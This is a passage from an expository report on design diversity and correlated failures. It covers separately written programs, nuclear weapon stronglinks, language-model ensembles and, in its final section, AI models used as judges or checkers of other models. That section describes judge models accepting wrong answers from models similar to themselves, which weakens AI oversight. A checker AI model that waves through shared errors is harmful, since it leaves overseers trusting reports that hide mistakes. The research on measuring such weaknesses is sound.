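The mixed pair was best in almost every comparison, probably because people and models find different inputs difficult. In the number-sequence problem, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, while commercial models failed on the same inputs only about 2.5% of the time. Some mixed pairs did better than independence predicts. The most extreme result, a 2.9-million-fold improvement, came from pairing people with weaker models. Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive because the human program provided nearly all the reliability.

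They also found a much larger effect of programming language than Nogueira and colleagues did. At one level of reliability on the number-sequence problem, a C++ program and a Java program from language models were 44,378 times as reliable together as one alone, compared with 193 times for a human-written pair. Their data cover only three short problems, though, and the largest figures occur where very few faulty programs remain. The results from the 224 problems are a better guide to how much a change of language usually helps. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made pairs of model-written programs more effective on two of the three problems. On one of them, the advantage peaked at the highest temperature, where a pair was 4.7 times as reliable as a single program. But that temperature left only about half as many working programs on that problem as the lowest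 did. Temperature made no difference to pairs of one human-written and one model-written program.

On the third problem, which involves writing out the factors of a factorial, the models shared a weakness. Commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 inputs, although people found most of those inputs only moderately difficult. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models did not exactly match the output format that the checker expected. If so, a vote among them could have rejected a correct answer in favor of several that were wrong in the same way.

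Versions that take little work to write can also be useful without a vote. *Jas* (2026) describes a project in which AI helps a single developer write the same software in several languages, so that the developer can compare the outputs and investigate any disagreement. The versions share a specification and whatever the AI learned in training, so they could all make the same mistake, which the comparison would not reveal. But a disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong, whether or not their failures are independent.

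## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Programmers who work separately can still find the same inputs hard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this idea into a probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The model treats each team's program as a random draw from all the programs that anyone might write to a given specification, some of which are more likely to be written than others. The *difficulty* of an input x, written d(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

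If two teams work without contact, the model treats their programs as two separate draws. On any given input the programs then fail independently, and both fail with probability d(x) × d(x). But the input also varies in use. Averaging over inputs, with each one counted as often as it occurs, gives

P(both fail) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

The mean of d is the average failure probability of one program, so the first term is the product rule. The second is the covariance term from the formula for two links in shared circumstances. Here d is the same for both programs, so the covariance is the variance of d, which cannot be negative. On average, therefore, programs developed separately under one method fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and equally often only if all inputs are equally hard.

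Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs:

| Input | Share of use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

One program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs both fail with probability 0.0037. If they failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.000034, about 110 times lower. If the first program has failed, the input was almost certainly number 3 or 4, so the second program also fails about 64% of the time.

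The dependence comes from variation in difficulty among inputs; hard inputs alone do not cause it. If these programs received only inputs 3 and 4, in equal numbers, each would fail 65% of the time and both would fail together 42.5% of the time, almost the 42.25% expected if their failures were independent.

Shared failures can reduce the benefit of extra versions even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no program fails on 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of the programs fail on any other input. A single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

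Inputs on which more than half of all programs fail are worse, because adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them. In another of their cases, a vote among seven versions did better than any larger one. The 419 inputs on which a third of the coding agents' programs failed are below this one-half threshold, so a large enough vote would get them right. But if new versions had the same one-in-three chance of failing on them, a vote among 15 would still be wrong about 9% of the time.

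### Inputs that expose hidden errors

An input can be difficult in this sense without being hard to think about. Bishop gives an example from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection programs. Some pairs of unrelated faults showed almost the same degree of dependence, which puzzled the researchers. The cause was an output that was 1 if any of several conditions was true (a logical OR). If a program wrongly calculates one condition as true, this changes the output only when all the others are false.

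Suppose the correct output is 0 on a tenth of inputs, and two programs independently make this kind of internal error, which is visible only on that tenth. The programs then fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Better programmers would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would still appear on the same inputs because the OR is part of the task.

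In NASA's guidance programs, two different faults in the part that detects bad sensors tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so they produced many coincident failures.

### Two methods with different difficulties

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. A method here is any set of constraints on development, such as a programming language or a way of testing. Each method has its own difficulties, dA(x) and dB(x), and the formula becomes

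P(both fail) = (mean of dA) × (mean of dB) + covariance of dA and dB.

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative, if the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other.

Suppose that programs written with method A fail one time in ten on a class of inputs that makes up 1% of the total. Programs written with method B fail one time in ten on a different class of the same size, and neither fails anywhere else. Both methods have an average failure probability of 10⁻³. Two A programs fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, like the two links in the severe-accident example. An A program and a B program never fail together, because the covariance of the two methods' failure probabilities is −10⁻⁶, which cancels the product of the averages.

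Negative covariance can lower the risk much less than positive covariance can raise it. In this example it can remove at most 10⁻⁶, because a probability can't fall below zero, while complete overlap between the two classes would add almost 10⁻⁴. If the classes share one in a hundred of their inputs, the risk is 10⁻⁶, the same as under independence. If they share one in ten, it is ten times higher. Two methods therefore need almost entirely separate weaknesses to match independence.

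A weaker result is easier to obtain. The square of dA − dB is never negative, so its average isn't either, and expanding the square shows that

P(A and B programs both fail) ≤ average of P(two A programs both fail) and P(two B programs both fail).

A developer with no reason to prefer two A programs to two B programs should therefore use one of each. The two programs may still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

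The advice to mix methods can fail if one method is clearly better. Suppose programs written by method A fail one time in 100 on a class making up 1% of inputs, and never elsewhere. Two of them fail together on one input in a million. Programs written by method B fail half the time on a different class, and one time in 50 on A's hard class. The methods have mostly different weaknesses, but an A program and a B program fail together on two inputs in a million, twice as often as two A programs.

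The result also doesn't carry over to majority voting, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Suppose three kinds of hard input are equally common, and programs written with each of three methods always fail on a different pair of them. Each kind then causes programs from two of the three methods to fail, so a vote among one program from each method is wrong on all three kinds. A vote among three programs written with the same method would be wrong on only two.

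### What the models assume

No developer picks a program at random from everything that could be written. Eckhardt and Lee accept that even experiments will rarely meet this condition strictly, and say they are interested in the long-run effect of a strategy. The claim that one method can't beat independence is about the average over all the pairs the method might produce, so a particular pair can do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, but one such pair doesn't disprove the model, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased.

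The assumption matters most when someone wants a figure for one system. To estimate d(x), a researcher needs many programs for the same task, which contest websites can supply. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) applied both models to 36,123 programs written to one specification. An ordinary project has two or three versions, so its engineers can't estimate the variance or the covariance this way. They have to measure how often the finished pair fails together.

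*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the models, which describe programs at a single moment, to programs that improve through debugging. Testing makes the versions more reliable but may also make them less diverse.

Both models also assume that the teams have no contact, so that for any given input, one program's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. An ambiguous specification is consistent with this assumption if every possible team would receive the same text, because the ambiguity simply makes some inputs more difficult. But if a coordinator happens to send the same wrong answer to both teams, the assumption no longer holds, and shared failures would normally be more common than the models predict. Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided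 against diverse software for its 777 for this reason, because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers.

The last assumption is that the profile of use, meaning how often each input occurs, is fixed. The general conclusions hold for any profile, so one can reject independence without knowing the profile. But the size of the dependence varies with the profile, so figures from a million random test inputs may not apply to a working system.

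The models also treat each input as an independent draw. That suits a reactor protection system, which may face demands months apart, but not a flight-control computer, where a failure on one sensor reading makes a failure on the next more likely. For such systems, Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating a whole flight as one input.

### What forced diversity has achieved

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulties in data from two experiments. It was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative for an experiment by Knight and Paul Ammann in which the researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and note that establishing it required 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any real project would have.

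The flight-control experiment at UCLA used six programming languages. Bishop reports that only two of its 93 faults were common faults related to the specification, and that both came from procedural problems: illegible text and a team that did not act on a change. Without a comparison group of six teams using one language, the experiment can't show whether using different languages kept this number low. Across several experiments, Bishop found that the choice of language had little to do with how often programs shared faults.

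PODS used two specification methods as well as two languages. Testing the finished programs against each other revealed only faults that came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five were in a single version, and two were in two versions. Diverse specification methods can't remove a gap in the requirements they all start from.

In a follow-up, researchers switched on faults from early PODS versions in pairs and measured how often both caused a failure. Some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. The strong negative dependence had an unusual cause. One program always output 1 when it was wrong and the other always output 0, so they could never be wrong on the same input. Negative dependence can therefore occur in real programs, but the developers had not arranged it.

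The recent experiments with language models fit the same pattern. Changing the model or the language brought voting groups only part of the way to independence. The largest gains came from pairing a person's program with a model's, probably the biggest difference in method tested so far. On the number-sequence problem, at a failure rate of one in 10,000, the improvement from a mixed pair was only 1.6 times smaller than independence would give. On the factorial problem, at one in 100,000, it was about 250 times smaller. In both cases the mixed pair did better than two programs of the same kind, as expected from the inequality, but the covariance was still positive.

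### Which model fits two stronglinks

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same reasoning to hardware, with operating environments in place of inputs. It builds on a 1987 model by R. P. Hughes, in which identical components fail independently within any one environment, but one pump's failure suggests that the environment is stressful and that the next pump is likely to fail too. Littlewood added a second type of component and obtained the same covariance formula. Unlike a pump, which may fail today and start tomorrow in the same conditions, a program with a given fault always fails on the same input.

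Two copies of one stronglink correspond to Hughes's model. Two stronglinks designed separately by different laboratories, with no instruction to make them different, correspond to Eckhardt and Lee's. Both laboratories find the same accidents hard to design for, so the links' failures should still be positively correlated. Two links required to use different physical principles correspond to Littlewood and Miller's model, in which the covariance may be small or even negative, but is not guaranteed to be.

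*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) distinguishes physical failures, which are governed by physical laws, from programming errors, which come from faulty human reasoning. A stronglink can fail because of physical processes or faulty reasoning. Having separate teams design the two stronglinks gives some protection against a designer's mistake, but none against a fire hot enough to soften both devices.

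The published claim about stronglinks that best fits Littlewood and Miller's model concerns the sources of the two signals. An accidental fall is hard for the trajectory link and easy for the intent link, and the reverse is true of a mistaken intent signal. A negative covariance requires this pattern.

The W76-1's electrical and magnetic stronglinks fit it too, at least for stray high voltage, since only the electrical one has open contacts. The pair with one link in the firing set and the other at the detonators fits it for local damage. The case is weaker for crushing, because both devices in each pair are mechanisms with moving metal parts, and a heavy enough blow can damage both. The MC3831's two magnetic links are closer to a single method.

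To show that the covariance for any of these pairs is small or negative, engineers would have to classify the accidents that leave a warhead able to detonate, estimate how common each kind is, and measure each link's failure probability in each kind. Littlewood notes that the data can come from different systems, as long as each record gives the type of component, the environment and whether the component failed. Engineers could therefore test the two links separately and still learn whether both are more likely to fail in the same kinds of accident. They would need joint tests only to find dependence within one kind of accident.

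Littlewood gives a simple way to do the calculation. In each environment, the estimated failure probability of a component type is (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). Engineers multiply the two types' estimates, weight the product by how often the environment occurs, and add up the results. His example uses invented data for 20 demands on a system with two components of each type:

| Pair | Estimated probability that both fail |
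|---|---|
| Two of type A | 0.0906 |
| Two of type B | 0.0756 |
| One of each | 0.0656 |
| One of each, if independent | 0.0288 |

The mixed pair is the best of the three, but its risk is still more than twice the figure for independence.

He thinks hardware engineers have a considerable advantage over software engineers because they often have failure records for many components. That is true of pumps but much less so of stronglinks, which rarely go through an accident. Laboratory tests can fill some of the gap, but a test that both links pass gives little information about where either is weak. Increasing the severity until each link breaks would be more informative, because it would show whether both are weakest under the same conditions.

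Littlewood's formula can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each link passed 998 tests in every environment without a failure, the estimated failure probability would be 1/1,000 for each link and one in a million for the pair. But the formula multiplies the two links' estimates because it assumes that the links fail independently within each environment, which the tests would not have checked.

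## Shared errors in separately trained models

An *ensemble* is a group of trained models whose outputs a developer combines, for example by majority vote or by averaging. It resembles a set of separately written programs, but its members may have more in common, because a trained model gets most of its behavior from its training data and developers working independently may collect much of the same data.

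An ensemble improves on its members only where they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If they err independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose all three are wrong on the same 8% of cases and independently wrong on about 2% of the rest. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the vote is now wrong about 8.1% of the time. A vote among a hundred such models would still be wrong on the shared 8%. Measuring each model's accuracy separately would not reveal the shared errors, because it is 90% in both cases.

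A similar limit applies when a developer averages numerical answers. If k models have errors of the same size, no common bias, and a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent models. With r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is worth only two independent ones.

### Image classifiers

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained several networks on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks still differed enough that averaging their predictions reduced the error on image benchmarks.

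Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted how often two classifiers were both right or both wrong about the same image and compared this with the rate expected from their accuracies alone. Networks of different designs agreed far more often than expected, while a network and a person agreed only a little more often than expected. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk later reported, in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, that the more the training methods of image models differed, the less correlated their errors were, and that the models formed better ensembles as a result.

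There is less evidence on random starts for language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 50 training runs of small language models, with ten random starts for each of five sizes. Training went similarly apart from a few outliers, but that similarity does not show how often the finished models get the same questions wrong.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. They used three sets of results:

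- 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models anyone can download;
- 71 models from 15 companies, many of them proprietary, answering 14,042 questions with four options on Stanford's Helm leaderboard;
- 20 models rating how well 60 resumes fit 30 job descriptions.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They then used a regression to estimate how much this rate changed with the models' developer, architecture and accuracy. The effects in the last three rows are in percentage points.

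| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the developer in whether two models shared wrong answers. Two strong models from different companies were more likely to share a wrong answer than two average models from the same company. In the resume ratings, errors were measured against human ratings. The errors of two average models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and a shared developer made no statistically clear difference. The resume result is harder to interpret because human ratings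 of resumes are subjective.

The rate of matching wrong answers matters because a disagreement can warn the user. If two wrong models chose at random among three wrong options, they would disagree two-thirds of the time. On Helm, when both models were wrong, they disagreed only 40% of the time.

But this measure does not show how often both models are wrong. Two accurate models that share most of their errors can fail together less often than two weak models that share a smaller fraction of theirs. Similarly, two very reliable stronglinks of similar design can fail together less often than two less reliable ones of different designs.

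Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, although some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job. In a second simulation, in which each firm hired one person, the firms hired the strongest group of applicants when each used the latest model from one of five companies. These models were more correlated with one another than randomly chosen models, but also more accurate.

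Other tests have found shared errors of a similar size. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting does not identify which one. Weaker models explain only part of the shortfall. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

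*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

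The same data give an example of conditional independence. When the researchers measured each answer relative to the model's own average for that question in that run, the correlation between repeated answers fell to between −0.01 and 0.03. The answers varied randomly around a typical answer that was itself wrong, so asking again reduces only the random part of the error.

### Forecasts from three developers' models

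Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro gave each model the question's title and background and asked for the probability of a "yes". The error is this probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

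GPT-4o's errors correlated at 0.82 with Claude's and 0.75 with Gemini's, and Claude's correlated at 0.74 with Gemini's. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula gives about 1.2.

Many of the events happened before the models finished training, so the models may have seen some of the answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so this kind of leak does not explain the result. The test would miss questions whose answers only one model had seen in training, or whose answers the models had seen but gave with less confidence.

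A larger difficulty is that each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people, without any contact, pick probabilities at random for events that happen half the time. If their picks average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will correlate at about 0.86, even though they share no false belief. A correlation of zero is therefore the wrong baseline for independent forecasters. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but a fair comparison would need the errors of individual people on these same 568 questions.

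Other results in the study are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so many of the outcomes were more predictable than the models' forecasts suggested. Part of the gap is probably because the models had only each question's title and background, while people could follow the news.

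GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested are well behind the leading models of 2026. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, newer models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

### Why separate models might err alike

Researchers usually attribute shared errors to overlapping training data, similar post-training, similar architecture, or training on other models' outputs. They have tested some of these explanations much more thoroughly than others.

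The best-tested explanation is shared data. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, formally analyzed *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components treat the same people badly. On benchmarks for algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. The systems tested were much simpler than today's language models, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on language models because developers rarely publish their full training data.

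Spiro found indirect evidence that models learn human mistakes from what people write. Across five topics, the models' average bias had a correlation of 0.87 with that of Metaculus users on questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The models and the users both overestimated the chance of a "yes" on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. But a correlation across only five topics is weak evidence, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

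The idea that post-training contributes to shared errors is mostly conjecture. Post-training is what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, and it often includes rewarding the answers that people prefer. Spiro suggests that this may give models similar habits of confidence, but did not test it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that a single model's outputs were less varied after such training. That result concerns variety within one model, not whether several models make the same mistake.

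Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same architecture, but they did not change the architecture while holding everything else fixed. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of a few published ones, so two with the same architecture may also have started from the same trained model and the same data. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) argues that architecture, training objective and web text together explain why ensembles failed to beat one fine-tuned model. Its evidence is that 54 types of grammatical error, ranked by success rate, came in nearly the same order for GPT-4o and a LLaMA model. This shows that the same types were hard for both models, but not which of the three causes was responsible or whether the models failed on the same sentences.

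Training one model on another's outputs (distillation) could also spread errors. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), researchers trained 20 student models on the same outputs from one teacher model. The students were very similar to the teacher and to each other, but all 20 had identical starting weights, and the researchers did not measure shared errors. A better test would check whether students of one teacher share more mistakes than students of different teachers.

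Models can also share a source when developers adapt them from the same published model. Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results for such models, because the amount of similarity depended on how the shared model was adapted. Knowing which component two models share is therefore not enough to predict how similar their errors will be.

The developer's name is an even poorer guide to whether models share errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that having different vendors is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt common models and evaluate on the same tests. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. In the Fermi estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably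 more correlated than others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in a small experiment that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. The Fermi researchers flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The problem could be larger on a multiple-choice test that models have nearly mastered, because questions with wrong keys make up more of the remaining apparent errors. This could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

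### What counts as independent

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection to these measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) To say that models agree too much, an analyst needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. They show that the conclusion depends heavily on that baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes.

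Most earlier baselines accounted for the models' accuracy but treated all questions as equally hard. As with separately written programs, two models can fail together more often than would be expected from their accuracies simply because some questions are harder than others.

Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which the probability that a model gets an item right is

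Φ(a × θ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly ability matters for that item, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They estimated θ, d and a from the models' answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated between models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allowed for unusually tempting wrong options.

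They applied this to 72 models on Helm and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On both, the correlations shrank substantially once the analysis allowed questions to differ in difficulty, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The simplest interpretation is that the models share few errors beyond those caused by hard questions and tempting answers.

A second experiment showed that this interpretation can also be wrong. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simpler models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees and have similar weaknesses. The random forests appeared uncorrelated when analyzed alone, because the method treated the cases they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared when the researchers added other kinds of models that got some of those cases right. Similarly, on Helm, OpenAI's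 models looked independent when analyzed alone but correlated once models from other companies were included.

So the method can miss shared errors when all the models in the sample are alike. More flexible baselines make this worse. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, the models are independent given some set of hidden factors. In an extreme version, each question has its own hidden list of which models will get it right, and once that list is fixed, one model's result provides no further information about another's. Such a baseline fits any data without explaining it, so analysts have to decide beforehand which similarities to count as expected.

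The objection does not change the measured failures. The vote on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time however independence is defined, and when two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. An engineer who multiplied the models' error rates would underestimate the risk whether the cause was hard questions or similar training.

The objection undermines the explanation, and therefore any prediction about the remedy. If a question is hard for any system, replacing one member of an ensemble with a model from another developer will not help much, but if the models fail because they learned the same false claim, a model trained on different data might get the question right. Item response theory cannot distinguish the two cases, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. Comparing the models with people can help. On the number-sequence problem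 in the programming experiments, language models rarely failed on inputs where many human programmers did, so some of the difficulty depended on who was writing the program.

Some evidence of shared errors also remains when the baseline gives each model two kinds of ability instead of one, an extension of the method that Jo and colleagues tested. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. Differences in subject, such as mathematics and reading, did not explain the clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share some errors because of their common origins. They could not settle the question for Helm, because its models varied along only one dimension, close to overall accuracy. That result is consistent with independence, but also with models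 too similar for the method to detect what they have in common.

### Reducing shared errors

A developer who cannot change how the models were trained can still choose which ones to combine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a 2026 paper on choosing ensembles, proves that if errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition if it is right where the others are wrong. The paper's method adds one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. The method helps less when all the candidates are highly correlated. It also requires questions with known answers, which developers need to measure how the candidates' errors overlap. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish these overlaps, since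 they already have the data.

Developers who train their own models have more options. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. This theoretical paper on yes-or-no classification distinguishes errors caused by the data from errors caused by random choices during training, such as the starting weights.

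If each model trains on its own independent data, the models' errors on any one case are independent. If each of k models is wrong about a case with probability q, all k are wrong about it with probability qᵏ. Across cases, the failures are still dependent because some cases are harder than others, as with separately written programs.

Training more models on the same data cannot make up for missing information. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing to γ the probability that every model fails on a particular input multiplies the amount of data ordinarily needed by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). In their example, the training data contain no one from a small group of qualified people, so every model may reject them. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people misses it about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in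 1,000 takes about 7,000 people, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 14,000.

Errors that come from random choices during training are easier to reduce. Cohen and colleagues show this for *replicable* learning methods, which usually make the same prediction about a case when the data change but the random choices stay the same. Let ρ be the largest chance that the predictions differ. A developer trains k models on one dataset with fresh random choices for each. If q is below one-half, then for at least 1 − √ρ of all possible datasets, the probability that all the models are wrong about the case is at most

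(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the guarantee is that three models all fail with probability at most 2.7% on 90% of datasets, whereas three models with independent data would all fail 0.1% of the time. A dataset among the other 10% could make all the models fail at once. Other settings in the proof cover more datasets, but the share left uncovered is always larger than ρ. Claiming a one-in-a-million probability of joint failure would therefore require ρ to be below one in a million, and the data needed for replicable learning grow roughly as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data among the models instead, unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

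Training two models on half of a dataset each makes them less accurate individually, but the chance that both are wrong can still be lower than the error rate of one model trained on all the data. Cohen and colleagues apply an earlier result by Aden-Ali and colleagues to this setup, assuming that the data contain no errors and that the learner can represent the correct rule. In the worst case, the chance that both models are wrong is then lower by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. This advantage is uncertain when the labels contain mistakes or no available rule is exactly right, because both models may then be wrong about the same cases.

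Separate data also help less if the models start from the same pretrained model. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a blind spot that causes every model built on it to fail on a certain case. If two developers adapt the same pretrained model, there is a 10% chance that both of their models fail on that case, even if they use entirely separate data. If they start from two independently trained models, the chance is 1%.

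## AI models used to check one another

Developers often ask one model to check another's work, for instance by grading its answers or reviewing its code. An error gets past the check only if the first model makes it and the second misses it. As with two stronglinks, the probability that both fail depends on how often the second fails when the first has failed. Shared errors make that rate higher than the checker's overall error rate.

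Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and a developer accepts an answer only if both models give it. If the models err independently and pick wrong options at random, about 7% of the first model's errors are accepted. Now suppose that, with the same accuracy, both models are wrong on 10% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the rate that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Then 30% of the first model's errors are accepted.

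A second model can be a better check than the models' shared errors suggest, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. A model that cannot factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Shared errors do the most harm when the checker can rely only on its own knowledge of the subject.

### Judges that favor similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how similarity between models affects such checks. They measure similarity with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

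CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. They then average over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p and q, and each question has n options, it is

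pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (n − 1).

In the example with shared errors, the models agree on 76% of the questions, while independent models would agree on about 65%, so the score is about 0.31. The score is zero when the models agree as often as independent ones would, and negative when they agree less often.

The score improves on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement and doesn't account for how confident each model is. But its baseline is still calculated as if all questions were equally hard, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies to it.

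In the main experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Similar models were often more accurate, but the link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If their accuracy was no higher when they wrote their own answers, the judge accepted at least half of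 the small Qwen model's wrong answers and about a third of the Llama model's.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't reliably prevent this bias, because judges also favored similar models from other families. A judge without an answer key probably compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it accepts mistakes it shares. Goel and colleagues warn that they have shown only a correlation. To show that similarity causes the bias, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

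Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gain was greater when the two models had made different mistakes beforehand. Controlling for the gap in accuracy weakened the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35.

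Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. More accurate models were more similar, as Kim and colleagues also found. Since people find it harder to spot the mistakes of stronger models, they may come to rely on AI checkers just as the checkers become less independent.

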